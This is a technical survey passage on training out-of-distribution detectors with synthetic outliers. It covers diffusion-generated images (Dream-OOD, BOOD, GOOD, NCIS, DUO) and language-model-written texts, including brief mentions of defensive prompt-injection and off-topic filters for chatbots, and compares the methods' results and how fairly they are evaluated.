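Outliers made from the normal data can't contain anything that the normal data lack, and they helped little against far outliers. Diffusion models, which generate images from text, add information from their own training data. Most of the methods below use Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about five billion captioned web images from a collection called LAION-5B. That collection includes many outliers, so these methods still depend on collected outliers, even though the engineer doesn't have to collect them.

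Training a diffusion model starts with damaged images. The program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ grows. A network receives the mixture and the image's caption and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this for dozens of steps. At each step it also computes a prediction without the caption and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which pulls the image towards the caption. In the first steps, the image is almost entirely noise, so the network can only fill in what it has learned about pictures with similar captions. The generated outliers are therefore based on what the network learned from a web collection,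 while Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs directly from the web.

### Dream-OOD

An engineer could simply write prompts for outliers. But people struggle to describe things they have never seen, as Du, Sun and colleagues point out in *Dream the Impossible* (2023), and outliers at the edge of the normal data are especially hard to put into words. Their method, Dream-OOD, searches for outliers among the vectors that represent words inside Stable Diffusion. The program

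1. trains an image encoder so that the vector of each normal image lies close to the vector of its class name;
2. measures the distance from each training vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and treats vectors with large distances as the edge of the normal data;
3. draws several new vectors from a small Gaussian cloud around each edge vector, and keeps the one farthest from its neighbours;
4. puts this vector into the prompt "A high-quality photo of a …", where the class name would stand, and generates an image;
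5. trains a new classifier on the normal and the generated images, with the usual classification loss plus the energy-based outlier loss from VOS.

The loss in step 1 is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\,t_y\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,t_j\cdot z/\tau}}$$

where $z$ is the image's vector, scaled to length 1, $t_j$ is the vector of class name $j$, and τ is 0.1. This is ordinary classification, except that fixed class-name vectors replace the learned final layer. It gathers the images of a class tightly around its name, so that a large distance in step 2 really does indicate an unusual image.

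The vector in step 4 does not correspond to any word. If it started from a jellyfish, a small variance gives images that still resemble a jellyfish, and the resemblance fades as the variance grows. A variance of 0.03 worked best. At 0.2, the images were so far from the normal data that they did little to tighten the boundary.

Du and colleagues generated 100,000 images for each of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, or 1,000 per class. All the methods in the table use the same type of classifier.

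| Training outliers | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, energy score | 77.07 | 80.19 | 89.46 | 48.68 |
| GAN images | 69.21 | 87.36 | 66.98 | 85.42 |
| VOS features | 79.48 | 73.98 | 90.03 | 49.02 |
| NPOS features | 85.90 | 46.68 | 89.04 | 44.00 |
| Dream-OOD images | 90.15 | 40.31 | 92.02 | 38.76 |

All values are percentages, averaged over four or five test sets of scenes, textures, plants and house numbers. Here and in the rest of this section, FPR95 counts normal data as positive, so it is the share of outliers accepted as normal.

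Dream-OOD beats the other synthetic-outlier methods on both datasets, and classification accuracy hardly changes. On ImageNet-100, however, its AUROC is only 0.4 points higher than the 91.64% of ReAct, the best method without outliers, which adjusts the internal activations of a trained classifier. That lead is no larger than the standard deviation over Dream-OOD's three runs, although Dream-OOD's FPR95 is 2.4 points lower than ReAct's.

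Du and colleagues also generated the same number of images from vectors chosen in simpler ways:

| Vector in the prompt | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Class name plus random noise | 88.83 | 89.91 |
| Class name plus noise trained to move away from normal images | 87.72 | 91.45 |
| Average of two class names | 87.09 | 90.82 |
| Name of a class outside the normal data | 85.87 | 87.84 |
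| Dream-OOD | 90.15 | 92.02 |

On CIFAR-100, even the worst of these choices gives about two thirds of Dream-OOD's gain over the energy score, so most of the benefit comes from having generated images at all. The choice matters more on ImageNet-100, where images generated from the names of the other 900 ImageNet-1k classes left the detector worse than one trained without outliers. These images certainly showed something outside the normal data, so a generated image can be correctly labeled as an outlier and still not be useful for training.

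### BOOD and NCIS

Two later methods keep the general plan of Dream-OOD but choose the vectors differently. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for vectors near the boundary between two classes. It nudges each normal image's vector in the direction that most raises its classification loss, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It keeps the 5% of vectors whose class changes in the fewest steps, pushes them two steps past the point of change, and generates images from them. With 100,000 images, AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 97.4%, compared with 90.2% for Dream-OOD. On ImageNet-100 the gain is only 0.4 points.

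A weakness of BOOD is that a vector that crosses the boundary between two normal classes, such as "cat" and "dog", may produce an ordinary dog instead of an outlier. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that taking too many steps past the boundary can have this effect, and detection was best with exactly two steps past it.

*Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) introduces NCIS. This method models the vectors of the normal classes with a neural network that can represent complex, curved distributions, and uses this network to help generate outliers. On ImageNet-100, NCIS has an AUROC of 93.3%, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD.

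### Steering the generator with a classifier

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object to altering word vectors. A small change to a vector may transform the image or leave it looking normal, and the engineer can't predict which. Changing the word also mainly varies the subject of a picture, but outliers can also differ in style or image quality. GOOD leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the image while it is being generated.

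This is possible because the program can estimate the finished image at every step by removing all the predicted noise at once. Call this estimate $\hat{x}_0$. Starting from pure noise and a prompt that names a normal class, such as "hen", the program

1. computes $\hat{x}_0$ from the current mixture $x_t$;
2. feeds $\hat{x}_0$ to an existing classifier of the normal data and computes an outlier score $G$;
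3. works out which small changes to the image would raise $G$ fastest;
4. takes the usual denoising step, adds those changes, and continues from step 1.

Apart from scaling factors, the added change is

$$\rho\,\nabla_{x_t}G(\hat{x}_0)+\mu\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}G(\hat{x}_0)$$

where ρ and μ set the strength of the steering. The first gradient passes back through the diffusion model, and the second acts on the estimated image directly. Neither requires any new training of the generator or the classifier.

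For image-level guidance, $G$ is the energy of the classifier's logits. At high strength, this produces hens in surreal colours or strange materials, often with an odd background. For feature-level guidance, $G$ is the distance from the image's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour among the normal images. These images look more realistic but have rare details, such as a distorted fur pattern or an unusual posture.

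Gao and colleagues used a range of guidance strengths instead of choosing a single best one, because weak guidance leaves images too close to normal and strong guidance makes them too easy to reject. They generated five images per class at each of 25 settings of image-level guidance, and 15 images per class at each of seven settings of feature-level guidance. For a hundred classes, that is 12,500 and 10,500 images, less than a quarter of Dream-OOD's total.

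| ImageNet-100 | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No generated outliers | 89.46 | 48.68 |
| Image-level guidance only | 92.29 | 32.23 |
| Feature-level guidance only | 91.98 | 32.93 |
| Both | 92.81 | 30.82 |
| Both, with a combined score at test time | 96.28 | 17.70 |

GOOD's main results correspond to the last row, and about half the gain in AUROC comes from the combined score rather than the generated images. That score is a weighted average of energy and neighbour distance, and the weight depends on how much the neighbour distances in the whole test set differ from those of held-out normal images. On a test set full of textures, for example, the weight shifts towards neighbour distance, which detects textures well. A detector in use gets a stream of mostly normal images with a few outliers of unknown kinds, so it can't set the weight for each kind.

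The row above it is the fair comparison with the other methods. In that row, GOOD's AUROC of 92.8% is between BOOD's 92.4% and NCIS's 93.3%, and its FPR95 is the lowest of the four diffusion methods. On CIFAR-100, GOOD reaches 94.7%, which is better than Dream-OOD but worse than BOOD. Gao and colleagues leave BOOD out of that comparison.

In a smaller experiment, Gao and colleagues took a diffusion model trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and guided it with a classifier trained on only five, which served as the normal classes. The guidance pushed the generated images away from those five classes and towards the five the classifier was not trained on. The diffusion model could generate these outliers because it had already learned the other five classes. A model trained only on the normal classes could not have generated comparable outliers.

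### Generated images that are still normal

A generator that starts from a normal class can easily produce another normal image, which training then treats as an outlier. When Du and colleagues averaged the vectors of two class names, the images usually showed one class or the other rather than a mixture. Adding random noise to the vectors produced either normal images or images far from the class.

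The formula from Steinwart and colleagues can be used to estimate the damage done by normal images among the outliers. Suppose there are a hundred equally common normal classes, and training uses equal numbers of normal images and outliers. If cats make up 1% of both the normal data and a web collection of outliers, an image of a cat is equally likely to come from either, and the detector can't learn to accept it. If cats are the only normal class, the same 1% does little harm. The few normal images in a random web collection are spread over many subjects, whereas Dream-OOD and GOOD start every image from a normal class. If half of their images still show the original class, normal images are only twice as common in the normal data as among the outliers, and even an ideal detector would give such an image only a 67% probability of being normal.

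The most extreme example is a check in BOOD, for which Liao and colleagues skipped the push across the boundary and generated "outliers" directly from the normal vectors they had selected. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 7.8% on CIFAR-100 and accepted 99.6% of outliers at the usual threshold. It could separate normal images from outliers, since reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 92.2%, but it ranked new normal photographs as stranger than house numbers and textures. The network probably memorised its normal training photographs and treated new photographs of the same classes like the generated images, which they resembled.

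Pushing randomly selected vectors across the boundary gave 89.8%, while pushing those closest to it gave the full 97.4%. The selection may help because a vector near the boundary needs fewer steps to cross it, and so is less likely to end up somewhere unintended.

The difference between a useful outlier and a useful normal image can be small. Du and colleagues also used their method to generate extra normal images, with narrower clouds around vectors in the dense middle of each class. With a variance of 0.01, adding these images raised classification accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.3% to 88.5%. Accuracy rose slightly with 0.02 and didn't change with 0.03, the best variance for outliers. This shows that the variance needs careful tuning, but it doesn't prove that Dream-OOD's outliers are mislabelled, because the two experiments start from different vectors.

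Dream-OOD and BOOD both filter vectors before generating an image, so they can't catch an unusual vector that produces an ordinary picture. GOOD comes closer to checking the image, because the classifier scores every intermediate estimate. But a high score only means that the image is unusual by the classifier's measure, and a picture of a hen with an odd comb could score high even though it still belongs to the hen class. An advantage of all these methods over VOS is that a person can look at the outliers and remove the bad ones, at least in a sample.

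### Traces of the generator

Even when generated images are outliers in content, a network trained on them can also learn to detect traces of the generator, such as a typical texture or composition, much as a network trained on noisy copies of normal images learns to detect grain. Test outliers are photographs, so a network that relied only on such traces would accept them all as normal.

These traces can be obvious. Du and colleagues noticed that ordinary prompts for the normal classes produce images centred on a single object, unlike many of the original ImageNet photographs. This may be why images generated from the names of 900 other classes were such poor training outliers. A network can tell them from the normal data by their composition, without learning much about what they show.

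Doorenbos and colleagues found that low-level image statistics easily mislead outlier detectors. The published CIFAR-100 results contain a possible example. Two of the test sets, iSUN and Places365, consist of photographs of scenes, but their results differ enormously:

| Training outliers | iSUN, FPR95 | Places365, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None, energy score | 73.6 | 82.1 |
| VOS features | 72.5 | 84.6 |
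| NPOS features | 51.7 | 79.1 |
| Dream-OOD images | 1.1 | 70.9 |
| BOOD images | 0.2 | 40.6 |

Dream-OOD's detector misses about 1% of iSUN scenes and 70% of Places365 scenes. A detector that had learned what scenes look like should perform much more similarly on the two datasets, so the gap more likely comes from how the images were processed. Stable Diffusion produces images of 512 by 512 pixels, and shrinking them to CIFAR's 32 by 32 leaves traces that iSUN's shrunken photographs may share. Nobody appears to have tested this by shrinking the iSUN originals in a different way, but averages over test sets that include iSUN probably overstate how well these detectors recognise unfamiliar content.

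Gao and colleagues also consider resizing a problem, and compared generators at two resolutions on CIFAR-100. The generator that produced 128 by 128 pixel images gave an average AUROC of 94.7%, compared with 93.3% for the 512 by 512 one, and needed about a tenth of the computation. The higher-resolution generator was better only on Textures, where fine detail matters.

Another remedy would be to also generate normal images and label them as normal, so that traces of the generator no longer indicate an outlier. Du and colleagues had suitable images from their experiment on classification accuracy but used them to train a classifier rather than a detector.

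### What the generator can't draw

Like CLIP, the generator is limited by its training on web photographs. Doorenbos and colleagues say that NCIS can't produce realistic outliers for fields such as medical imaging, because it relies on Stable Diffusion's fixed image decoder. They suggest using diffusion models trained for those fields. But training a model on X-rays requires a large collection of X-rays, and if that collection includes diseases missing from the normal data, the engineer already has real outliers.

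The problem is milder with textures. On ImageNet-100, detectors trained with images from Dream-OOD, BOOD and NCIS accept between 45% and 54% of the Textures test set as in-distribution. NPOS, which generates features instead of images, accepts 9%, and a plain nearest-neighbour score that uses no training outliers accepts 13%. Gao and colleagues explain that texture images are easy to recognise by their features, but that images with similar features are hard to generate with Stable Diffusion. The prompts may contribute just as much to the problem, since all three image-generating methods start from classes that mostly contain objects, and a slightly altered teapot looks little like a close-up of braided rope.

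These tests barely cover the opposite problem, outliers that are too similar to the normal data. The ImageNet-100 detectors are tested on plants, scenes and textures, although all the methods try to place their outliers near the normal data. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a generated dog-like animal would help a dog-breed classifier reject an unknown breed.

### The cost of generation

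Du and colleagues needed 8.2 hours to train an ordinary ImageNet-100 classifier and about the same with VOS. Dream-OOD took 8.2 hours to align the vectors, 10.1 hours to generate 100,000 images, and 8.5 hours to train the final classifier. The total of 26.8 hours is more than three times as long as VOS took, and the AUROC was two points higher. Du and colleagues used several RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, an older consumer model, but don't say how many, so the same work on a single card might take much longer.

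Liao and colleagues report only 16.7 hours for BOOD and almost the same for Dream-OOD. Most of the difference from the earlier figure comes from the alignment, which took them only 0.6 hours, probably because they timed it on CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller. The generated images take up nearly 12 gigabytes.

GOOD needs no alignment, but steering makes each large image take 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one. Its 23,000 images therefore take as long as about 131,000 unguided ones, so generating fewer images saves storage but not computing time. NCIS takes the most computing time to prepare. According to Gao and colleagues, extracting the vectors of the normal images takes up to 13 hours on eight A100 data-centre processors.

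All of this work is done before the detector goes into use, and it must be repeated whenever the normal classes change. The detector itself is an ordinary classifier and runs as fast as one. For comparison, a person can check a few hundred random photographs in an afternoon. Karzanov and Detyniecki avoid generating images by making their outliers as feature vectors during training.

### Using the diffusion model as the detector

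A diffusion model can also detect outliers directly instead of generating them for training. The model trains only on normal images. To test a new image, the detector adds noise to it, uses the model to remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. A model trained only on faces should restore a face better than a house number.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains why this can fail. If each image is a single number, with normal images always −1 or +1 and outliers 0, the model can't tell −1 from +1 under heavy noise, so its best guess is close to 0. It then restores the outliers almost perfectly and gets every normal image wrong by about 1.

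DUO therefore adds a second measurement. It changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how strongly the network's internal features respond. In the example, a small change shifts the guess towards −1 or +1 most easily when the value is near 0, so the response is strongest for the outliers that the model restores well. DUO puts both measurements on a common scale and combines them, using only normal images to choose the weights.

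Javid and colleagues tested DUO on twelve pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and photographs of faces. Its average AUROC was 89.7%, compared with 83.8% for the best earlier method and 81.7% for one based on restoration alone. Its AUROC on individual pairs ranged from 100% to near chance. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, DUO reaches 83.9% on house numbers, 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 54.4% on faces. On house numbers, Dream-OOD's classifier reaches 87.0% and BOOD's 98.4%, but both use class labels and a generator trained on web images, while DUO uses neither.

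DUO therefore suits anomaly detection, where there is only one normal class and BOOD would have no boundary between classes to cross. However, DUO needs enough normal images to train a diffusion model, and a few hundred photographs of intact screws are probably too few. Each test image also requires 197 passes through the network, or 0.28 seconds on an A100.

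## Outlier texts written by language models for text classifiers

A language model can directly write training outliers for a text classifier. This requires neither CLIP nor an image decoder, so there is no gap between image and text vectors to correct. However, real text is also easy to download, so it is a practical alternative to generated outliers.

### Wikipedia sentences as training outliers

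In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on three text classifiers. The first predicted the topic of messages from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts to online discussion groups. The second sorted the questions in the TREC dataset into 50 types, and the third classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The training outliers were single sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The networks were small and needed only two epochs of fine-tuning, with the same loss as for images.

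| Normal data | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR90 before | FPR90 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 97.7 | 42.4 | 4.9 |
| TREC questions | 82.1 | 99.3 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
| SST film reviews | 61.6 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 27.3 |

All values are percentages, averaged over ten test sets such as emails, restaurant reviews and image captions. FPR90 is the share of normal texts wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 90% of outliers.

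The source of the sentences made little difference. With books from Project Gutenberg in place of Wikipedia, AUROC on the film reviews was 90.1%.

One of the ten test sets for the film-review classifier consists of film reviews from another website, IMDB. Outlier exposure raised AUROC on these from 54.3% to 85.9%, but someone sorting film reviews is unlikely to want the detector to reject them. Part of the gain therefore reflects differences between datasets, such as in length and formatting, rather than in subject.

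Differences in formatting can also spoil the training. For example, if the normal reviews are all in lower case and the Wikipedia sentences keep their capitals, a network can reach a low loss by checking for capital letters, and it will then accept any outlier written in lower case. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore processed the Wikipedia text to resemble the normal data, though they give no figures for the improvement. For a language model that reads one character at a time, they put the Wikipedia text into lower case and deleted every character that the normal data lacked.

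### New classes named by a language model

Wikipedia sentences are far outliers for most classifiers. A classifier of news about politics, sport and business will have more trouble with an article about health, which is written in the same style. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, generate outliers of this kind. Their program

1. gives GPT-3 the names of the normal classes and has it continue the list, five times over;
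2. removes synonyms of the normal classes with the help of a thesaurus;
3. picks one of the new names at random and has GPT-J, a smaller language model, write an example of it, with one real example from each normal class in the prompt;
4. repeats step 3 until there are 100,000 examples;
5. trains a classifier on the normal and the generated texts.

The real examples in step 3 make GPT-J more likely to match the style of the normal data, which is also the purpose of processing the Wikipedia sentences. Xu and colleagues deleted the names of the actual test classes from the list to keep the test fair.

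Some generated texts still belong to a normal class, and the usual loss then trains the classifier to be unsure about them. On a version of TREC, this cut classification accuracy from 96.6% to 71.3%. Xu and colleagues therefore use a gentler outlier loss on pairs of a normal text $x$ and a generated one $x'$:

$$\max\big(0,\;c(x')-c(x)\big)$$

where $c$ is the maximum softmax probability. If the classifier is 90% confident about a normal text and 60% confident about a generated one, the loss is already zero, whereas the usual loss would keep pushing the 60% down. With the gentler loss, accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on every dataset. When the training outliers were real texts from the test classes, the usual loss detected outliers better, which supports the view that mislabelled generated texts cause the damage.

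Xu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with some classes held back as test outliers. Average AUROC was 5.5 points higher than with the best earlier method. Most of their comparisons used AUAC instead, which averages a classifier's accuracy as it answers a growing share of its inputs, starting with those it is most confident about. Every answer on an outlier counts as wrong. Training with the generated texts raised AUAC by about 3 points over training without outliers, and training with Wikipedia sentences raised it by about half as much.

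Giving GPT-J the true names of the test classes improved the result only slightly, while training the classifier on real texts from those classes improved it far more. This indicates that the main shortcoming is in the texts GPT-J wrote, not in GPT-3's guesses about which classes might turn up.

### Outliers written to match a test set

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a much stronger generator, Llama 3 70B Instruct. Their two main sets of normal data were Civil Comments and BeaverTails. Civil Comments contains reader comments from news websites, labelled as toxic or not. BeaverTails contains requests to a chatbot and its responses, labelled as harmful or not. The normal part of BeaverTails covers unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating.

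The far outliers were school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and beginners' programming problems in Python (MBPP). To imitate them, Abbas and colleagues had the model write ten problems on varied topics, then used some of these as examples in a second prompt that asked for new problems with solutions. For the near outliers, they used a single prompt with real normal texts as examples. To generate film reviews, they gave the model news comments and asked it to write a positive review for each positive comment and a negative review for each negative one. They then removed invalid, repetitive, very long and very short texts.

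The detector was Llama-2 13B, fine-tuned to sort texts into three classes: acceptable, harmful and outlier. In most cases it was trained on about 6,000 texts, split roughly equally among the classes. For comparison, Abbas and colleagues trained the same detector with real outliers. They also computed four standard scores, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy, from a classifier trained without any.

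| Normal data | Test outliers | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, generated | AUROC, real | FPR95, generated | FPR95, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Mathematics | 69.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News comments | Python | 88.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News comments | Film reviews | 82.3 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| News comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 68.7 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
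| Unethical requests | Mathematics | 91.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Unethical requests | Python | 94.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unethical requests | Sex, drugs and weapons | 72.0 | 84.6 | 94.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Unethical requests | Discrimination and hate speech | 59.0 | 74.4 | 86.4 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

All values are percentages. The column without outliers shows the best of the four scores for each pair. FPR95 counts normal data as positive.

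On far outliers, generated texts work as well as real ones. On near outliers, they give about nine tenths of the AUROC gain from real outliers when the normal texts are news comments, but only a little over half when the normal texts are unethical requests. Training with outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on normal texts. With outliers about sex, drugs and weapons, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.9% with generated outliers and to 73.5% with real ones. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the original classifier and training a separate detector, which did about equally well when Abbas and colleagues tried it on news comments.

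The detector did somewhat worse when a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the outliers. It accepted 13.6% of the film reviews and 18.8% of the ToxiGen statements, but still none of the mathematics.

Another experiment concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during its training. One such model picks the better of two responses 98% of the time in ordinary chat but only 58% in mathematics and programming, so its scores there are best ignored. A detector trained on generated outliers separated ordinary chat from mathematics and programming with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a detector trained on real outliers.

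#### How much the generator was told

Abbas and colleagues tailored the generated outliers behind these results to each test set. They prompted for film reviews to match the film review test set and listed minority groups in the prompt for ToxiGen. The mathematics prompts even require four hash marks before the final answer, as in GSM8K. In the tests with BeaverTails, where the detector's input also includes the solutions, the detector could get a perfect score just by looking for those marks.

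The experiment therefore resembles the one in which Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the correct names of the outlier classes. It shows that an engineer who can describe the expected outliers in detail often doesn't need to collect them. The real outliers in the comparison have the same advantage, because they come from the training split of the dataset used for testing. Abbas and colleagues did not compare their texts with unrelated real text, such as Wikipedia sentences.

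They did run one test closer to ordinary outlier exposure, in which the training outliers included no programs. A detector trained on generated mathematics and generated statements about minorities rejected every Python problem at the usual threshold. But programs look nothing like news comments. They report no similar test on near outliers of a kind missing from training.

The label "outlier" is also debatable for ToxiGen, because when a website wants to remove toxic comments, its filter does no harm by treating a toxic statement as one. Of the 145 statements that the detector failed to reject, it correctly labelled 111 as toxic or harmless.

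### Whether the generator's style becomes a cue

If people wrote the normal texts and a language model wrote all the training outliers, the classifier can reach a low loss by learning to recognise machine-written text. It would then accept outliers written by people as normal. The modality gap causes the same problem when sentences serve as outliers for normal images.

Abbas and colleagues' results suggest that a detector trained on machine-written outliers doesn't always learn only to recognise machine-written text. Their detector rejected 90% of the film reviews in their test, which were written by people. The result on ToxiGen is less informative, because a language model wrote those statements too, and a detector that had learned only to recognise machine-written text could do well on them.

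Chatbot filters provide evidence of a more serious problem. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained filters for two internal tools at the bank JPMorgan Chase. One detects off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot. The other detects prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the instructions of a search tool for financial reports. They trained the filters on real user queries as harmless examples and generated queries as violations, but tested them only on real queries that people had labelled.

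To make the violations more realistic, Lakara and colleagues used three language models in a loop. A generator writes violations. A discriminator receives a real query and a generated one, predicts which is real, and outputs an explanation. An optimizer then rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the features that revealed which query was generated and to strengthen those that led to wrong predictions.

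| Filter | Generated violations | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | Single prompt | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Off-topic | After the loop | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Prompt injection | Single prompt | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Prompt injection | After the loop | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmless queries and for violations.

The off-topic test had 154 harmless queries and 46 violations, so a filter that accepts everything would have an accuracy of 0.77 and a macro F1 of 0.44. The filter trained on violations from a single prompt scored barely higher. Its accuracy and macro F1 imply that it caught only about two of the 46 violations. After the loop, the filter caught roughly half of the violations but also blocked about 15% of the harmless queries.

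A filter that had learned to spot machine-written text would fail in this way, but the experiment doesn't prove that this was the cause. The loop changed the content of the violations as well as their style, and the test had only 46 violations. When Lakara and colleagues let the loop rewrite the discriminator's instructions too, the instructions drifted from distinguishing real and generated text to distinguishing safe and harmful text, because the two distinctions coincided in the training data. They therefore kept the discriminator's instructions fixed.

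An alternative is to generate the normal texts as well, so that both classes share the generator's style. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) used GPT-4o to write descriptions of a chatbot's purpose together with on-topic and off-topic requests. Its two filters had an AUROC of 99% on new texts from GPT-4o and performed about as well on texts from three other language models. On JailbreakBench, an independent set of harmless requests and attempts to get round a chatbot's restrictions, their AUROCs were 80% and 92%.

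The change of style may have caused the drop, but the task also changed. Chua and colleagues paired each JailbreakBench request with a randomly chosen chatbot description, so even harmless requests were usually off-topic. The filter may have been right to reject some requests that the test counted as acceptable.

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes a method that creates training outliers without a generator, by deleting keywords from normal sentences or replacing them with random strings. The rest of each sentence stays the same, which should prevent the classifier from relying on style. However, the random strings could introduce an artifact of their own, as noise does in images.

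### Variety

Generating more outliers with a language model helps only if the texts differ from one another. Xu and colleagues combined several continuations of their class list because they noticed that a single one tended to stay within a narrow group of classes. Chua and colleagues put random seed words into their prompts for the same reason.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that their generated outliers may be more varied than the real ones, but their only evidence is a UMAP plot, and the mathematics problems they print seem repetitive. Two of the three are about how long two people need to finish a job together, and the prompt that produced them contained a problem of the same type. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), a study of detecting machine-written text, found that texts by language models lie closer together than texts by people.

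Low variety did no visible harm with mathematics, since almost any mathematics problem differs from a news comment. It probably matters more for near outliers, where a narrow set of examples leaves much of the boundary unconstrained. Abbas and colleagues expect larger sets of generated text to improve detection further, but they did not test this because they kept theirs about as large as the real sets. Xu and colleagues found that 1,000 generated texts were enough to beat training without outliers on all four of their datasets.

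## Real and substitute outliers compared under the same conditions

With CIFAR-100 as normal data, outlier exposure with web pictures reached an AUROC of 87.9% in 2018, and Dream-OOD later reached 90.2% with images from a diffusion model. Without any outliers, the 2018 network scored 73.1% and the one in the Dream-OOD paper 77.1%, so the web pictures added more (14.8 points) than the generated images (13.1 points). Neither comparison shows which outliers are better, because the two papers also used different networks and different test outliers. Their FPR95 values, 38.5% and 40.3%, aren't comparable either, because the two papers use opposite conventions for that metric.

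Pretraining can matter more than any of this, as VOS's jump from 60.4% to 97.8% with CLIP showed.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed the tests in more than a hundred recent papers from the main machine learning conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets. They also point to papers whose detectors were trained or tuned on the test outliers. The first version of OpenOOD had a related flaw, because some of its training outliers belonged to the same classes as its test outliers.

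### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test changes only the source of the training outliers and keeps the network, its starting weights, the normal images, the outlier loss, the score and the test outliers the same. No source may contain classes from the test outliers, and the experimenter tunes the settings on a separate set of outliers. For example, OpenOOD v1.5 reserves 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for tuning its CIFAR detectors and leaves those classes out of the test.

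Comparisons of real and substitute outliers should use the same loss, because the loss can matter as much as the source of the outliers. OpenOOD v1.5 includes four methods that train on the same real outliers. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, their AUROC on near outliers ranges from 77.1% to 88.3%, while a plain classifier trained without outliers gets 80.3%. Testing only the weakest of the four would therefore suggest that real outliers do harm.

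Two other conditions, quantity and outside knowledge, are harder to keep equal. Comparing 1,000 photographs with 1,000 generated images tests which kind is more informative per image, but an engineer may prefer to compare a day's work on each, which could mean a few hundred checked photographs against 100,000 generated images. As for outside knowledge, Stable Diffusion learned from a very large set of captioned web images, so a fair comparison would pit its outliers against photographs drawn from the same set. Text outliers depend on CLIP, so the image outliers they are compared with must also be used with CLIP. Park and colleagues did this when they replaced outlier images with class names, and got about the same accuracy.

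### Generated outliers against narrow real ones

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) comes close to a fair comparison of real and generated outliers. They trained two standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with the usual outlier exposure loss and changed only the training outliers, which were images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs or generated images.

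The generated images come from a GAN trained on CIFAR-100, with two extra terms in the generator's loss. One rewards images that look similar to normal ones, as measured by the features of a pretrained network. The other rewards images on which six classifiers of the normal data disagree. If $p_t(x)$ is the prediction of classifier $t$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, the disagreement among $T$ classifiers is

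$$H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}p_t(x)\Big]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}H\big[p_t(x)\big]$$

Suppose one classifier is certain that an image shows a dog and another is certain that it shows a truck. Their average prediction is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of zero. The disagreement is the difference, 0.69. If both classifiers predict 50% for each class, the disagreement is zero. For CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues kept images with a disagreement between 0.4 and 0.8.

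This may avoid a weakness of the older GAN by Lee and colleagues, whose generator learned to produce images that the classifier already treated as outliers. Classifiers can disagree strongly only if at least some of them favour particular classes, so images that cause strong disagreement are more likely to reveal mistakes that training can correct.

| Network | Training outliers | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
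|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 79.52 | 78.98 | 80.97 |
| ResNet-50 | House numbers | 80.02 | 79.95 | – |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 83.11 | – | 82.97 |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 84.40 | 81.65 | 87.02 |
| Wide-ResNet | None | 81.84 | 80.54 | 81.46 |
| Wide-ResNet | House numbers | 82.77 | 82.97 | – |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 82.98 | – | 84.45 |
| Wide-ResNet | Generated | 85.63 | 84.31 | 87.23 |

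The values are AUROC in percent for each set of test outliers. A dash marks a test set that also supplied the training outliers.

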